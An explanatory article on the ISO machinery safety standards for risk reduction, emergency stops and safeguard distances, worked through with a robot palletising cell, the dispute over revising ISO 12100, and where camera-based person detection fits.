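# Emergency stops, risk reduction and safeguard distances in machinery safety, and how automated monitoring fits alongside them

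## What machinery safety standards are and how they fit together

Machinery safety standards are technical documents on how to design machines so that they do not injure people who work with or near them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, publishes many of them, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes those on electrical equipment. Three ISO standards together describe how to keep a machine from hurting someone who comes too close. ISO 12100 covers how to assess and reduce risk, ISO 13855 covers where to position safeguards, such as how far a sensor must be from a moving part, and ISO 13850 covers how an emergency stop must behave.

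### A robot cell and the basic terms

In an example factory cell, a robot arm lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. A steel fence surrounds the arm on every side but one. A light curtain guards the open side, where a worker fetches the full pallets. It is a row of infrared beams between two posts, and it sends a stop signal as soon as something interrupts a beam. Red emergency stop buttons are mounted on the fence. Some years later, the owner adds cameras and software to detect people in the images.

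ISO 12100 gives the terms used to describe this cell. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as anything that could cause it. The moving arm is a hazard for as long as it runs, and a box that slips from the gripper is one that appears without warning. The hazard zone is the space in or around the machine where a hazard can reach a person. In this cell, it covers the space the arm and its load can sweep through and the floor where a dropped box might land. ISO also counts a group of machines that work together as one machine, so the designer has to consider the conveyor and the robot together.

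Risk combines the probability of harm and its severity. The arm could kill someone, and a designer can do little about that because the arm has to be strong and fast enough to do its job. The designer can change how likely the arm is to hit a person. ISO assumes that a hazard left without protective measures will sooner or later lead to harm, so "nobody would walk in there" is not a valid reason to leave the opening unguarded. The risk that remains once protective measures are in place is called residual risk.

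A safeguard is either a guard, which is a physical barrier, or a protective device, which is any other safeguard. The fence is a guard and keeps people out. The light curtain is a protective device that lets people through and depends on the arm having stopped by the time they reach it. This is why much of the engineering around light curtains concerns time, distance and the reliability of the components between the beam and the brakes.

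That chain from beam to brakes stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. This is a safety function, ISO's term for a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Counting the boxes on the pallet is not a safety function, because a wrong count endangers nobody. A protective stop is one that a safeguard triggers automatically, while an emergency stop requires a person to decide to stop the machine and operate a control.

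### Who writes the standards

ISO/TC 199, Safety of machinery, is the committee responsible for all three standards. ISO created it in 1991, and the German standards institute, DIN, runs its secretariat. Its members exchange documents with ISO's committees on robotics and artificial intelligence, and the outside bodies in liaison with it include Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. ISO/TC 199 prepares its texts with CEN/TC 114, the machinery safety committee of the European Committee for Standardization, under a cooperation treaty called the Vienna Agreement. The same text can therefore be published as an ISO standard, then as a European standard with "EN" in front of its number, and then as a national standard. For example, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of a standard on robot cells, is identical to the ISO text and is numbered BS EN ISO 10218-2.

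National bodies vote on each draft, and a text needs at least 75 per cent of the votes to become an International Standard. Most of the experts who write the standards come from companies. Nelson Shea (2025) reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the group that updated the robot standards had 160 members, most of them from industry. Company experts know the machines best, but their employers pay for the safeguards, so it matters that other people also read the drafts.

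ISO 12100 is being revised, and voters have rejected two drafts, the second at the end of 2025, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells risk assessment software. One objection, from the French labour ministry, was to the second draft's rules for moving transmission parts, such as belts and gears. That draft allowed sensors where guards were not practicable, whereas the European Union's new Machinery Regulation allows only fixed guards, or movable ones with an interlock that stops the machine when someone opens them. The third draft, out for comment since August 2026, drops the sensor option. The 2010 edition remains current until a draft passes.

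### Types A, B and C

Machinery standards form a hierarchy of three types. ISO 12100 is a type-A standard, which means it gives concepts and a method that apply to any machine. It gives no dimensions for specific machines. Type-B standards each cover one subject that applies to many machines. Type B1 standards, such as ISO 13855, cover particular aspects of safety, including distances, surface temperature and noise. Type B2 standards, such as ISO 13850, cover particular kinds of safeguard. A type-C standard covers a single machine or group of machines in detail. The type-C standard for the stacking cell is ISO 10218-2. Its second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers robot cells from integration and commissioning to dismantling.

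Where a type-C standard departs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, includes this rule in its procedure. To place a light curtain, a designer first looks for a type-C standard for the machine, picks one of the safeguards it offers and uses the distance it specifies. If there is no type-C standard, the designer calculates the distance from the formulas in ISO 13855. The type-C standard takes precedence only for machines that fall within its scope and whose builders have followed it, so a designer cannot take a single value from a robot standard and use it for a machine that is not a robot cell.

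An annex to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of the new ISO 12100, explains how to use the three types of standard together. Voters rejected the draft, but the annex repeats guidance that ISO had already published as a technical report. The annex treats a type-C standard as the result of a risk assessment that experts on that kind of machine have already done. The manufacturer still has to check that the standard covers this particular machine and every significant hazard on it. Suppose the owner of the stacking cell wants to add a unit that wraps each finished pallet in hot-shrunk film. If the robot standard does not cover the heat, the designer has to assess that hazard from the beginning under ISO 12100, using type-B standards for help.

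### Voluntary standards and the presumption of conformity

ISO cannot require anyone to follow its standards. The word "shall" in them binds manufacturers who choose to claim conformity or whose customers have written the standard into a contract. By law, however, machinery in Great Britain must meet the essential health and safety requirements in the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, and European Union law does much the same. These requirements mostly describe results, and a standard describes one detailed way to achieve them.

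The presumption of conformity connects standards to the law. When a government formally lists a standard, its authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A manufacturer may take another route but then has to prove that the machine meets those requirements, so manufacturers have a strong practical reason to follow the standard even though it is voluntary.

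The presumption of conformity a manufacturer gets depends on the type of standard, according to the explanatory notes in the British list, the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0139/26* (2026). A type-A standard does not give a full presumption on its own. This seems right, since a designer could follow every step of ISO 12100 and still build a poor guard. A type-B standard gives a presumption for the requirements it covers if a type-C standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that its solution is adequate for the machine. A type-C standard also gives a presumption for the requirements it covers, based on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

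The department can also list a standard with exceptions. After an objection to EN 1829-1:2021, on high-pressure water jet machines, it concluded that the standard did not adequately address, among other things, the reliability of the controls that start the water flow. The standard stays on the list but gives no presumption of conformity on that point, fitting errors, vibration or ergonomics.

The listed edition of a standard may also be out of date. ISO replaced the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 in November 2024, but the British list of August 2026 still names the 2010 edition. If a firm builds the stacking cell for a British customer and places the curtain by the 2024 edition alone, it follows the newer engineering but cannot cite the list in support. IBF Solutions describes the same problem in the European Union, where using the older listed edition offers legal certainty but the law also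 expects machines to match the state of the art. A cautious builder would probably calculate the distance under both editions and use the larger one.

The standards also cost money to read, with ISO charging 227 Swiss francs for ISO 10218-2. Following rulings of the European Court of Justice, the European Commission proposed rules in October 2026 to guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

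### A person walks into the cell

Suppose a worker sees a crooked box on the pallet and walks through the opening to straighten it while the arm is still moving.

The first relevant decision came years earlier, when the designer chose a fence for three sides and a light curtain for the fourth. ISO 12100 governs that choice through its risk assessment, which starts by defining the machine's limits and ends by deciding whether the risk is low enough. Because the machine is a robot cell, the designer also had to check what ISO 10218-2 allows.

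ISO 13855 covers where to place a light curtain so that a machine's arm stops before a person whose hand breaks a beam can touch it. The separation distance is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard zone that gives the arm time to stop. Designers calculate it from how fast a person approaches, how long the whole system takes to respond, and how far a hand can get before the curtain detects it.

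The signal then has a fraction of a second to travel from the curtain through the control system to the motors and brakes. ISO 13849-1, another type-B standard, covers how reliably those parts work and grades them by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Reliability and position can't make up for each other, because the arm will stop too late if the curtain is too close, even with a flawless circuit, and extra distance won't help if a relay sticks.

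The worker is now standing beside the pallet, and the arm is still. The beams behind her are clear again, so the light curtain cannot detect her. ISO calls this whole body access, and ISO 13855 requires the designer to take further measures against a restart with someone inside. The designer can either place controls such as the reset button where nobody can reach them from within the safeguarded space, or add a way to detect people inside it. A separate standard on the problem, ISO 12895, is in preparation.

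Meanwhile, a colleague across the aisle has seen her go in and hits the nearest emergency stop button. ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) requires that a single human action start the emergency stop. It treats the function as complementary to other protective measures, so an emergency stop adds to safe design and safeguards but replaces neither. If those earlier measures have worked, the arm has already stopped by the time the colleague hits the button.

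The cameras captured all of this. Their software marks each person in the picture, warns a supervisor, keeps a log and may ask the robot to slow down or stop. As long as nobody relies on it as a safety function, it is a monitoring layer, and if it misses the worker she is no worse off than before it was installed, because the curtain still protects her. The annexes to ISO's 2025 draft do not require ISO 13849-1 to be applied to software used this way, and they list monitoring devices among the parts of a control system that may perform no safety function. But the colleague might get into the habit of pressing reset whenever the screen shows an empty cell, or the owner might move the curtain closer to the arm to save floor space because the cameras detect people earlier. A missed detection could then put a moving arm next to a person, so the software would meet the definition of a safety function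 and have to satisfy requirements it was not designed for. Its status depends on how people use it, which can change without any change to the code. Its use of cameras does not settle the matter either way, since ISO 13855 includes two kinds of vision-based protective device among the safeguards it covers.

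## How risk is assessed and reduced under ISO 12100

Under ISO 12100, designers set the limits of the machine, identify its hazards, estimate the risk from each hazard and evaluate whether that risk is low enough. These steps make up risk assessment. If the risk is too high, designers move on to risk reduction and then repeat the assessment, since a new fence or sensor changes the risk and may create new hazards.

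ISO's second draft of a new edition, from October 2025, sets out the loop in full. Voters rejected that draft, but it reproduces the 2010 flowchart of the method unchanged, according to IBF Solutions.

Under ISO 12100, designers aim for the greatest practicable reduction in risk. They must consider four factors, in order of priority: the machine's safety throughout its life, its ability to do its job, its ease of use, and the cost of making, running and dismantling it.

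### Setting the limits and finding the hazards

The limits of a machine describe what it does, who comes near it, how much space it takes up and how long it should last. ISO expects the designer to consider users who differ in size, strength, age, eyesight, hearing, training and handedness, as well as other people who may be nearby. The operator of the next machine probably understands the danger, an office worker may know only the site rules, and a visiting child knows neither.

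For the stacking cell, suppose the boxes weigh 20 kg and the arm moves them at up to 2 metres per second. A worker steps through the opening 12 times in an eight-hour shift to fetch a full pallet and spends about 30 seconds inside each time. A technician replaces the suction pads on the gripper every few months, and a cleaner sweeps up at night. The description should also include pad wear and cardboard dust, because a worn pad can drop a box and dust can interfere with a light curtain.

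The limits also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as walking in to straighten a crooked box. The assessment excludes illegal misuse and behaviour that nobody could readily predict, with an exception for cyber threats. ISO treats a break-in to the control system as a new way to trigger an existing hazard, for instance by removing the limit on the arm's speed.

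Once the limits are set, the designer identifies hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping, and in every task. Normal running is a small part of this. ISO's list of tasks also includes teaching the robot its movements, clearing jams, restarting after an unplanned stop, finding faults and cleaning, which bring people close to the moving parts. The designer also considers malfunctions, which can happen because damp has softened a box, the power dips or the software contains an error. The drafts add a cause that the 2010 edition lacks, the unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence in the machine.

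People can also behave in unintended ways. ISO's examples include reflexes, carelessness, stress, taking the "path of least resistance" and giving in to pressure to keep the machine running. A worker with a lorry waiting outside may not follow the instruction handbook.

Accident records help, but ISO warns designers against treating a clean record as a sign of low risk. For example, ten cells that run for five years give 50 cell-years of experience. If the true rate were one death in 500 cell-years, which few manufacturers would consider good, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no deaths in that time.

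### Estimating the risk

The designer then estimates the risk for each situation in which a hazard can reach someone. Risk has two elements, the severity of the harm and the probability that it occurs. The probability depends in turn on three things:

- how much people are exposed to the hazard
- how likely a hazardous event is, such as the arm moving while someone is within its reach
- whether the person could avoid or limit the harm

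ISO gives no formula beyond this and leaves designers to decide whether to multiply scores, add them or look them up in a table.

The designer must base severity on the worst harm that could realistically occur, even if it is not very probable. If a machine's arm could crush a worker against a loaded pallet, for example, the severity is death. Exposure depends on why people need to enter the hazard zone, how often, for how long and how many people enter. The designer estimates the probability of a hazardous event from reliability data, accident history or comparison with other machines, and considers events caused by people's actions as well as by part failures.

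A worker's chance of avoiding harm depends on skill, awareness, agility and, above all, the machine's speed. At 2 metres per second, the arm covers half a metre in a quarter of a second, which is roughly how long a person takes to react to something they see. A worker standing between the pallet and the fence may also have nowhere to go. The designer should therefore assume that even experienced workers have little chance of avoiding harm here.

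To keep the risk estimate from being too optimistic, ISO 12100 requires it to cover tasks for which someone must suspend the safeguards, such as some kinds of fault-finding. Where the designer relies on training, skill or personal protective equipment, the estimate must reflect that these are less reliable than proven technical measures. It must also account for the possibility that people will defeat the safeguards, and their reasons for doing so. For example, if the light curtain stops the arm whenever a badly placed pallet sticks out through the beams, someone will eventually bypass it.

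Software makes it easier to hide that a safeguard has been defeated. The second draft required the designer to identify where safety functions are not separated from the machine's other functions, and how far people can access them. According to IBF Solutions, the third draft, published in the summer of 2026, drops this requirement. That seems a loss for a cell like this one, where someone may later connect camera software to the robot's controller.

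### Why two careful assessors can disagree

ISO 12100 lists the elements of risk but prescribes no scale for them. A separate technical report, ISO/TR 14121-2, describes several methods for estimating risk, and designers choose among them. Useful data are often missing, so in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible, in words or rough scores, and assessors can easily disagree.

A less obvious hazard in the cell remains after the worker breaks the beams and the arm stops. A box still hangs from the arm's suction pads, two metres above the floor where she is standing. If the suction fails, the box will land with about 390 joules of energy, which could kill her.

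Suppose the firm scores exposure, hazardous event and avoidance from one to five points each, adds the scores and requires further measures at nine points or more. One assessor gives exposure five points because the worker goes in 12 times a shift. A colleague gives it two because 12 visits of 30 seconds come to six minutes, or 1.25 per cent of the shift. Both frequency and duration are on ISO's list of factors, so neither has made a mistake. They agree on two points for the event, because suction rarely fails, and three for avoidance, which makes the totals ten and seven. The first assessor asks for a gripper with mechanical fingers that hold the box if the suction fails, and the second asks for no change to the gripper.

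The choice of method can affect the result as much as the choice of assessor. If the method had required action wherever the harm could be fatal, both assessors would have asked for the better gripper despite disagreeing about exposure.

ISO advises designers to put their resources into reducing risk "rather than attempting to achieve absolute precision in risk estimation". This is sensible for the moving arm, where any assessor would conclude that the opening needs a safeguard. It is less helpful for the hanging box, where the estimate decides whether anyone acts at all. The estimate also helps determine the required performance level, which is how reliable the control system must be, so a difference of a few points can change the hardware.

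### The order of reduction

Once the designer decides that a risk is too high, ISO's three-step method sets the order of measures. Inherently safe design comes first, then safeguards and complementary protective measures, then information for use.

Inherently safe design means changing the machine itself, without adding guards or protective devices. It is the only step that can remove a hazard. If a moving part could crush a hand, the designer can widen the gap until a hand fits in safely, or narrow it until a hand can't get in. The designer can also reduce force, mass or speed. A 20 kg box moving at 2 metres per second carries 40 joules of kinetic energy, and at 1 metre per second it carries 10, because the energy rises with the square of the speed. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of the arm, which is much heavier than the box, to a quarter.

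Other design choices keep people away from hazards. If the greasing points are outside the fence, nobody has to go in to grease the arm. The robot also does this, since it replaced people who lifted boxes beside a moving conveyor. But ISO warns that automatic loading and unloading equipment can create hazards while people are correcting faults, so the tasks around a jam need as much attention as the stacking.

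ISO 12100 puts design first because features of the machine itself, such as a gap too narrow for a finger, are likely to stay effective. Experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail and that people defeat them.

Where design cannot reduce the risk enough, the designer adds safeguards. The simplest is a fixed guard, which people can remove only with tools. ISO requires one wherever operators do not need to enter the hazard zone during normal operation. If they need to enter often, a fixed guard is a weak choice because someone will eventually not put it back. The designer then uses a movable guard with an interlock, or equipment that detects people, such as a light curtain.

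ISO lists features of a machine that can rule out relying only on a light curtain or other detection device: a tendency to throw out material, emissions such as noise or dust, an erratic or very long stopping time, and an inability to stop in the middle of a cycle. The first is a problem for the stacking cell, because a light curtain can stop the arm but can't catch a box that flies off it towards the aisle. The designer needs a better gripper, or a path for the arm that never swings a load towards the opening.

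Complementary protective measures belong to the same step. They include the emergency stop, ways to isolate the machine from its energy supply, and provisions for rescuing trapped people.

Information for use covers signs, warning signals and the instruction handbook. It comes last because it does not make the machine itself any less dangerous. A warning only works if each person notices, understands, remembers and obeys it, and visitors may never have seen the handbook. Designers also depend on the user of the machine to put the information into effect. ISO therefore bars them from substituting information for other measures that they can apply correctly. It still requires the information because people need to know about the risks that remain. The handbook must describe those risks, safe working practices, the training people need and any protective equipment they should wear.

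The employer then adds measures such as supervision, procedures and training. So there are two levels of residual risk, one when the machine leaves the designer and another, ideally lower, after the employer's measures. ISO prefers the designer to do as much as possible, since measures built in during design are usually more effective.

### One full pass through the cell

Applied to four of the cell's hazards, the three steps might give the following result.

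| Hazard | Safe design | Safeguards and complementary measures | Information for use | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes a worker who is fetching a pallet | Lower speed near the opening | Fence, light curtain, emergency stop | Procedure for fetching pallets | The control system fails just as someone enters, or someone has bypassed the curtain |
| Box falls from the arm or flies off it | Mechanical fingers on the gripper, path that keeps loads away from the opening | Fence strong enough to stop a box | Replacement interval for the suction pads | A damaged box slips through the fingers |
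| Conveyor chain draws in fingers | Chain on the side away from the worker | Fixed guard over the chain | Instruction to isolate the power before removing the guard | A technician runs the chain with the guard off |
| Arm moves while a technician looks for a fault inside the fence | Test points outside the fence | Low speed, and a control that moves the arm only while the technician holds it | Training for technicians | The technician is within reach of a slow arm |

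The designer now evaluates the risk again. ISO requires this after each of the three steps, including a check for hazards that the new measures have created. This cell has at least two. The fence has made a narrow space in which the arm could trap someone against the steel, so the designer moves the fence outwards or restricts the arm's range. The curtain allows whole body access, so after a worker has passed the beams, the stop has to hold until someone deliberately operates a control from a position with a view of the space. The designer then estimates the risk again with both changes in place.

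The arm could still kill the worker at the pallet at the reduced speed. The fence and curtain only make it less likely that the arm is moving while she is within reach.

The loop ends when the designer can show adequate risk reduction, which under ISO 12100 requires much more than a low risk score. The designer must have considered all operating conditions and all the ways people intervene, dealt with any new hazards, and told users about the residual risks. The measures must work together without making the machine harder to use or worsening the operator's working conditions. The designer must also document the assessment.

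Comparing a machine with a similar one can help evaluate its risks, provided that the similar machine meets its own type-C standard and the two have comparable hazards, technical specifications and uses. ISO gives the example of a band saw for meat and a band saw for wood, where the designer still has to assess the risks that come from the different materials. The same would apply to a cell that stacks boxes and a cell that stacks sacks of powder.

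The loop can start again years later. In the drafts, the "designer" can also be a user who makes a safety-relevant modification, and the third adds a note that people can apply the standard to existing machinery, as the preview in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) shows. An owner who installs cameras in the cell and then moves the light curtain because of them takes on the designer's role.

### The dispute over the new edition

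Two drafts of the revised ISO 12100 have failed a vote. ISO opened voting on the first on 13 December 2024, and when voting closed on 7 March 2025 the draft had failed among the members of CEN, the European standards committee. The second, which ISO's cover page shows was open for voting from 28 October to 23 December 2025, failed at both ISO and CEN. In slides dated April 2026, *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), France named two major unresolved points, one about the phrase "tolerable risk" and the other about guards on moving transmission parts, and said it would vote no again unless the third draft made progress on them.

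The drafts define tolerable risk as the level of risk that a society accepts in a particular setting, based on its present values and, at a minimum, in line with the law. The 2010 edition did not define the term, and European law uses "residual risk" instead. Residual risk is whatever remains after protective measures are taken, while tolerable risk is the threshold at which the designer can stop reducing risk.

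The trade unions object to the threshold. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage*, an article on the work of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the term is widely used internationally, but the EU's Machinery Regulation does not recognise it. The ETUC wants the standard to follow the legal wording. The ISO working group made no further progress on the definition when it went through the comments in February 2026.

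France objects more specifically to a new flowchart of the whole process in the drafts. It lets a designer who finds a risk tolerable leave the loop without going through the reduction steps that European law requires. France fears that manufacturers will take this as an invitation to "accept risks that could have been reduced". It also finds the definition of tolerable risk too vague and subjective for use in Europe. It asked the working group either to remove the flowchart or to link tolerable risk to residual risk in it, so that designers would have to show that the protective measures had reduced the risk enough.

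There is a reasonable case for the term "tolerable risk". ISO points out that all products involve hazards and therefore some residual risk, so designers need a way to decide when they have done enough. The definition treats legal requirements as a minimum. A note to it explains that a risk is usually tolerable when further feasible measures, including financially feasible ones, would not significantly reduce it. On that reading, a manufacturer could not call a risk tolerable if a cheap cover would remove it.

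The note does most of what France wants, but it contains the word "usually", and the flowchart has no such condition. In the case of the hanging box, the assessor who gave it seven points would follow the flowchart out of the loop at once, and nobody would ask whether mechanical fingers were affordable. France's proposed link would require the assessor to ask, and adding it would mean redrawing one diagram. It is hard to see what the supporters of the term would lose by agreeing to it.

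The argument about transmission parts concerns what the second draft allowed when neither fixed nor interlocking guards were practical. The designer could then use protective devices such as light curtains or, failing those, other safeguarding methods. Requirement 1.3.8.1 of the Machinery Regulation allows only fixed or interlocking guards, so a manufacturer could have followed the standard as drafted and broken the law.

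National authorities and industry representatives discussed this in Brussels on 27 April 2026. According to the draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2026), some argued that physical guards should not be the only compliant solution, while others stressed the need to support the regulation's safety objectives on mechanical hazards. The group broadly agreed that the draft under discussion needed to be improved and aligned with the law.

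Physical guards are mostly the better engineering choice for drive chains. People rarely need to reach a chain while it is running, so a fixed guard does not obstruct their work. It can also hold back pieces of a broken chain, which a light curtain can't. The best argument for allowing sensors is that people who need frequent access may take a guard off and leave it off. An interlocking guard largely solves that problem, because the machine will not run while the guard is open. The regulation makes no provision for the few machines on which neither kind of guard is practical. The second draft did, but it left the manufacturer to judge what was practical.

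In the stacking cell, the rule would apply to the chain under the conveyor. It would not affect the light curtain at the opening, because the arm handles the boxes and is not a transmission part.

The third draft accepts one of France's two points. According to IBF Solutions, it drops the sensors for transmission parts but keeps the flowchart that includes tolerable risk. The preview published by Certifico shows that the definition is also unchanged. The ballot opened on 20 July 2026 for 12 weeks, so it was due to close in mid-October. Under the procedure described in ISO (2026), a draft that reaches the 75 per cent threshold goes on to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. If the third draft falls short, the working group will have to decide whether to write a fourth.

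The new edition of ISO 12100 has missed its European deadline. The European Commission had asked for the standards that support the Machinery Regulation by 20 January 2026, a year before the regulation applies to new machines. IBF Solutions concluded that Europe could at most adopt the 2010 edition again in that time. The Commission has been checking about 670 existing standards against the regulation and will attach restrictions where they fall short. A manufacturer who sells a stacking cell in the EU in early 2027 will therefore probably use the 2010 edition alongside the 2023 regulation, and will have to find the gaps between them without much help from ISO.

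## How far a safeguard must stand from the hazard

A light curtain protects a worker only if the robot arm has stopped before she can reach it. ISO 13855 gives the separation distance that this requires as a formula in millimetres:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is a person's approach speed, T is the overall system response time, DDS is the reaching distance, and Z is a supplement for factors such as measurement errors.

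To derive the formula, suppose the curtain detects a hand at time zero. Because there are gaps between the beams, the fingertips are already a distance DDS past the curtain. They have S − DDS left to travel, which takes (S − DDS) / K seconds. The arm stops after T seconds, so the hand meets a stationary arm only if (S − DDS) / K is at least T. Rearranging gives S ≥ (K × T) + DDS. Some devices can measure a person's position inaccurately, and for those the designer adds Z.

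ISO defines S as the shortest distance between the detection zone and the hazard zone, regardless of where the person enters. If the owner of the stacking cell fits a longer gripper, the hazard zone grows towards the opening, and the curtain may then be too close. Where one curtain protects people from several hazard zones, such as those around the arm and the conveyor, the designer calculates S for each and uses the largest.

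This example assumes that ISO 10218-2, the type-C standard for robot cells, refers to ISO 13855 for this distance instead of specifying its own.

### Approach speed

ISO 13855 uses 2000 mm/s for hand and arm movements and 1600 mm/s for walking. A hand can move faster than a person walks, but only within arm's reach.

Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety controls, explains how to choose between the two speeds. The designer starts with 2000 mm/s. If S comes out above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate it with 1600 mm/s, but must use at least 500 mm even if the new result is smaller. S must always be at least 100 mm.

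The 500 mm minimum prevents a machine that takes longer to stop from having a shorter safeguard distance than one that stops sooner. For example, if a machine stops in 0.18 seconds and has a reaching distance of 128 mm, S is 488 mm at 2000 mm/s, and the designer keeps that figure. If another machine with the same reaching distance stops in 0.20 seconds, S is 528 mm, which allows the designer to recalculate at 1600 mm/s and get 448 mm. The minimum raises that distance to 500 mm.

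Whether people really move at these speeds is a separate question, which the next section takes up.

### Response time

T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the machine has achieved the intended risk reduction. This usually means the machine has stopped, but ISO notes that it can achieve that reduction while parts are still moving.

According to Pilz, T is the sum of the response time of the safety-related devices, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. For the stacking cell, suppose these are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.05 seconds, which makes T 0.45 seconds. At 1600 mm/s, a person covers 720 mm in that time. Braking accounts for 576 mm of this, the electronics for 64 mm and the tolerance for 80 mm. A designer who is short of floor space will therefore gain much more from better brakes than from a faster controller.

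On a new machine, the designer can also measure T ten times and use the highest result. If nothing about the machine changes, there is a one in eleven chance that the next stop will take longer than all ten. Someone enters the stacking cell 12 times a shift, so about one stop per shift would exceed the measured maximum, usually by very little. The tolerance has to cover this, along with measurement uncertainty and factors such as friction. It can't make up for measuring under the wrong conditions, though. Ten stops with an empty gripper at half speed would give a T that is too short for an arm carrying a 20 kg box at full speed.

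### Why brake wear matters

The measurements describe the brakes as they were on the day of the test. If after some years the arm takes a third longer to stop, 0.48 seconds instead of 0.36, the total with the 0.04 seconds for the electronics is 0.52 seconds. That exceeds the time allowed, including the tolerance, by 0.07 seconds, so the curtain is 0.07 × 1600 = 112 mm too close.

This is hard to spot, because a technician who tests the curtain by putting a hand through the beams will see the arm stop and is unlikely to notice an extra 0.12 seconds. Only a new measurement of the stopping time reveals the problem. If the handbook gives the longest stopping time that the curtain's position allows, which is 0.41 seconds here, the technician can compare the measurement with it. ISO 13855 now has a mandatory annex on the time and distance information that suppliers must provide.

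The 2024 edition also includes a supplement in Z for braking torque lost to wear. *3D detection zone* (2026), a leaflet from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) on positioning cameras and 3D scanners, describes this supplement as one for moving machinery such as vehicles. For a robot bolted to the floor, it makes sense to include expected wear in the tolerance in T.

### Reaching through the curtain

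The curtain in the example detects objects at least 30 mm thick, so a finger can pass between the beams before something thicker, such as the palm, triggers it. For a curtain this fine, the 2010 edition gives DDS = 8 × (d − 14), where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects. Here, DDS is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm.

With Z at zero, the higher speed gives a distance of (2000 × 0.45) + 128 = 1028 mm. Because this is above 500 mm, the designer may use the walking speed instead, which gives (1600 × 0.45) + 128 = 848 mm.

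The 8 × (d − 14) rule appears to still apply in the 2024 edition for curtains that detect 40 mm or less. DGUV gives the new formula for the next band, from 40 to 55 mm, as 12 × (d − 40) + 208. At 40 mm, both formulas give 208 mm. The contents list of ISO's 2022 draft puts the boundary between the two bands at 20 mm, which would have moved a 30 mm curtain into the upper band. The published edition puts it at 40 mm, so the 848 mm is unchanged.

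Reaching distance grows with d because an arm gets thicker towards the elbow, so a sensor that reacts only to thicker objects lets more of the arm past. At 14 mm the rule gives zero, and at 55 mm it gives 388 mm, which corresponds to a forearm with the hand outstretched. Above 55 mm the sensor may miss the arm altogether, so the designer has to assume 850 mm for a whole outstretched arm. A device that detects 55 mm can therefore stand 462 mm closer to the hazard than one that detects 56 mm. In the 2010 edition this jump came at 40 mm, so the new edition is less strict for devices between 40 and 55 mm.

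### Reaching over and under it

A worker can also reach over or under the curtain. The designer works out a reaching distance for each route, and DDS is the largest of them. The 848 mm is correct only if reaching through the beams gives the largest distance.

The distance for reaching over depends on the heights of the curtain's top edge and the hazard, and can be as much as 1200 mm for a low curtain. DGUV finds that it is at most 250 mm once the top edge is 2200 mm above the floor, which is still more than 128 mm. If the cell's curtain is 2200 mm high with nothing above it, and the arm swings boxes past at the least favourable height, DDS becomes 250 mm and S becomes 970 mm. A steel panel above the curtain or a taller curtain would solve this.

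For devices that detect only objects of 70 mm or more, a top edge of 1400 mm is enough, because the 850 mm allowed for reaching through already exceeds any distance gained by reaching over. The leaflet's later recommendations give the greater height for the coarser devices, which appears to be a mistake because it contradicts the leaflet's calculations.

The 2024 edition adds rules for reaching under the curtain. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze says the 2010 edition required only that the lowest beam be no more than 300 mm above the floor, which leaves plenty of room for an arm. The 2024 edition has one rule for when the gap under the curtain plus d is 40 mm or less, and another for larger gaps. For the cell's 30 mm curtain, the second rule applies when the gap exceeds 10 mm. If a worker could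 get a whole arm under the curtain, and this counted as 850 mm as it does for reaching through, S would rise to 1570 mm.

A solid sill would close the gap, but the worker needs to get a pallet truck through this opening. The curtain therefore has to run almost to the floor, where trucks and pallets can hit it. That raises the chance of damage and false stops, and false stops give people a reason to bypass the curtain.

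### The supplement Z

Z is zero in the example because the beams of a light curtain are in a fixed place. A scanner or camera instead calculates a person's position, and can get it wrong. Z adds up several allowances. According to DGUV, they cover:

- errors in locating the person, and in locating the machine if it moves
- errors from reflections, if there is a retroreflector near the sensor
- lack of ground clearance under moving machinery, and its falling braking torque
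- the size of the smallest object the device detects, because a body part may have to be partly or completely inside a 3D detection zone before the device reliably detects it

DGUV works through an example of a robot with a 3D camera device above it, using a T of 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 mm. If the device can detect objects as small as 55 mm, S is (1600 × 0.3) + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm. At 70 mm, S is 1450 mm, and at 200 mm it is 1580 mm. Improving detection from 200 to 70 mm shortens S by only 130 mm. Going from 70 to 55 mm shortens it by 477 mm, because the designer then has to allow for the reach of a forearm instead of a whole arm.

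With the stacking cell's T of 0.45 seconds, the same three devices would need 1213, 1690 and 1820 mm. These distances apply to camera devices built and certified as safeguards. All three are longer than the curtain's 848 mm, even before adding any delay from image processing, which a later section covers. Replacing the curtain with cameras would therefore probably take up more floor space.

### Walking along a detection zone

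The curtain stands across the worker's path, while a laser scanner mounted near the floor has a flat detection zone that she walks into along its length. According to DGUV, the standard treats any approach at more than 30 degrees to the zone as a right-angle approach, and uses a separate method for shallower approaches.

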